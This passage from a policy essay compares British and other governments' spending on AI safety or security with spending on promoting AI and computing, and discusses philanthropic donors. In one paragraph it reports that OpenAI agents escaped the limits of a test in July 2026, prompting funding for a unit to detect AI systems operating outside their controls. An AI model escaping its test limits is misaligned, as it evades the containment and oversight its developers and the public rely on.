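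Suppose a danger grows so that the right budget for it rises by 5% a year, but ministers change the budget only when the right amount is at least 50% above the current one. The budget stays the same for eight years and rises by 55% in the ninth. A frightening speech that year would seem to have had a very large effect, though most of the increase was overdue. The speech might still have mattered if it made ministers act a year or two earlier than they otherwise would have.

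For AI, this research predicts flat budgets in most years and occasional jumps when attention is high, but not which description of the danger will be popular at the time. Large changes can also have routine causes. In the spending plans of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), funding for the Met Office, the national weather service, rises by 39% in 2027/28 because a supercomputer payment is due, then falls back the next year.

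### British money for AI, 2023 to 2026

Britain has published enough figures to compare money for AI safety or security with money for promoting AI and buying computers. The 2025 figures come from DSIT (2025) and two accounts of that June's spending review, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* and one by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The 2026 figures come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the research funder UKRI, and a June debate in the House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*.

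| Date | Safety or security | Promotion and computing | Official wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m for a taskforce on foundation models | | Growth, public services, safe AI |
| June 2025 | £240m for the AI Security Institute over four years | £2bn for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, including the institute's £240m and up to £500m for a Sovereign AI Unit; up to £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh | "Security" had replaced "Safety" in February |
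| October 2025 | Annual plan for the institute: £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30 | | "Maintain current operations" |
| 2026 to 2030 | | £1.6bn from UKRI, its largest single area | AI research with practical benefits |
| June 2026 | | £1.1bn hardware plan, including up to £400m to buy chips | Sovereign AI |
| October 2026 | £120m more for the institute; £165m for biosecurity; £154m for cyber defence; £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit | £60m more for the Sovereign AI Fund | Security and sovereignty; "rogue" AI systems |

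Some entries may overlap, so the columns can't be added up to give a reliable total. Most are also promised spending, and DSIT warns that its own figures are a guide and may not match what it ends up spending.

The first £100 million came five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted it. The warnings may still have changed what the money paid for, because the taskforce later turned to safety research. Spending totals alone would not show that change.

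Britain was also spending heavily on AI before anyone in government talked about extinction. PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023) reports spending of more than £2.5 billion between 2014 and the end of 2023. That averages about £250 million a year, roughly four times what the institute now gets.

The institute kept its funding after dropping the word "safety" from its name. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit", and four months later ministers promised the £240 million. He also kept one danger from the older vocabulary, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them. Under the new name, the institute opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000 each. Government Technology's *New Challenge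 Fund launched for AI security research* describes the fund's aims as protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and building public confidence in AI.

But the planned cut to the annual budget was small, from £66 million to £60 million, or 9%. With inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. Budget researchers would expect a government to make a cut like this to a programme that it is content with and no longer thinks about much. The change of name may have saved the institute from a deeper cut or made no difference, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

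### The October 2026 budget

The plan lasted a year, until the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026. If ministers spread the money over the same four years, it would raise the institute's budget by half, to £90 million a year. The chancellor, John Healey, presented the full package of more than £700 million on 28 October. Roughly two-thirds of it, about £480 million, was for protection, which covered the institute, biosecurity, cyber defence and the new agentic unit. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) likewise described the earlier announcement, of about £600 million, as largely for defence against health and security threats.

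Several things had changed since the flat plan of October 2025. In July 2026 some OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister for an update on the incident (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Warnings about extinction surged that month, and Britain had a new prime minister and a chancellor preparing his first budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the extra funding to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

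The contents of the package favour that explanation. The £40 million unit will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, which is very close to what had just gone wrong. The Treasury justified the money by arguing that growth depends on resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Someone worried mainly about extinction would have been more likely to ask for an international agreement, though the extra money for the institute's research would suit them too. The unit also accounts for less than 6% of the package.

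It is odd, given how the register works, that the government paid for an emergency unit to deal with a danger it still classes as chronic. The July edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water and police systems and a "digital resilience failure" based on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, but not escaped AI. A risk evidently doesn't need a place in the register to get money. A place may help, since pandemics have a high score and billions of pounds in funding, but Covid-19 could also explain the money.

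### Money for promotion and for present harms

The institute's £240 million and the October increase total £360 million. UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI is more than four times that, not counting the hardware plan or the supercomputer. Chueri and Törnberg found that parliamentary speakers' proposals similarly favoured investment.

Money for present harms is harder to find. The October package includes £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. Kyle said that his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which opened in October 2023 with total funding of up to £400,000. That is 1/250 of the taskforce's initial funding, and it is the strongest support in these accounts for the view that catastrophic risks have crowded out everyday ones.

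The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Regulators of privacy, equality and online safety deal with harms from AI as part of their ordinary work, and no budget line shows how much of that work concerns AI. The cyber money also pays for protection against attacks that already happen, including £24 million for public services such as hospitals and schools. In October 2026, ministers increased the institute's budget and announced the jobs research in the same package, so the two kinds of spending did not move in opposite directions. The published figures can't show whether the jobs research would have been larger without the institute.

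### Other governments

Published figures for other governments are thinner, but they allow a rough comparison.

| Government | Safety money | Promotion or computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $10m for the AI Safety Institute, in the spending law of March 2024 | $1.8bn that the Defense Department requested for AI for the same financial year |
| Canada | C$50m for an AI safety institute, in the budget of April 2024 | C$2bn for computing, in the same budget |
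| European Union | About €9m for outside help in testing models for dangers such as loss of control, in 2025 | A €20bn fund for AI "gigafactories", announced in February 2025 |

Canada's budget is the most useful of the three because one government made all the choices at once. It gave computing 40 times as much as the safety institute. It set aside C$50 million for workers whose jobs AI might affect, the same as for the institute, so at least in this case a present harm received as much money as a catastrophic one.

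Wording does not easily explain the American figure. The organisation that published the extinction statement is American, as are most of the companies whose leaders signed it, yet Britain's first £100 million was about twelve times what Congress allowed for the American institute a year later. A more likely reason is that a British government with a majority in the Commons can fund a new body quickly, while an American president has to get the money from Congress.

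The European figure understates how much the EU has done, because its main response is the AI Act, which requires companies to test their own models at their own expense. Licences and limits on release, the remedies suggested by the metaphor of keeping Pandora's box closed, will always look small in a public budget because companies bear the cost. Public spending alone would suggest that the EU cares less about dangerous AI than Britain does, which is hard to believe when the EU has the stricter law.

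Four governments and a handful of decisions are enough to reject some simple claims. Extinction warnings weren't necessary for Britain's first grant, and the loss of the word "safety" didn't stop later grants. The figures can't show how much money a framing adds, because in every case the warnings, the products and the politics changed within months of each other.

### Donors

Private donors can prioritize a danger long before the public has heard of it. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016. It looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and it had already been considering AI alongside pandemics and other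 global catastrophes.

In these cases, donors who already believed in the danger helped fund the organisations before they issued their best-known public warnings. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars, and in 2023 the institute organised the letter calling for a pause. Open Philanthropy gave about $5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in May 2023.

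This doesn't make the warnings insincere, and many of the scientists who signed them had no connection with the donors. But it does make a rise in philanthropic spending poor evidence that a framing works on funders. Trippenbach and colleagues also had their goal before their wording. They already wanted limits on AI when they tested campaign messages to find the words that would win support for them.

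OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's £100 million. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and they will get scientists used to the companies' products. Both companies' leaders signed the extinction statement, but the companies would have a commercial reason to make the offer even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.
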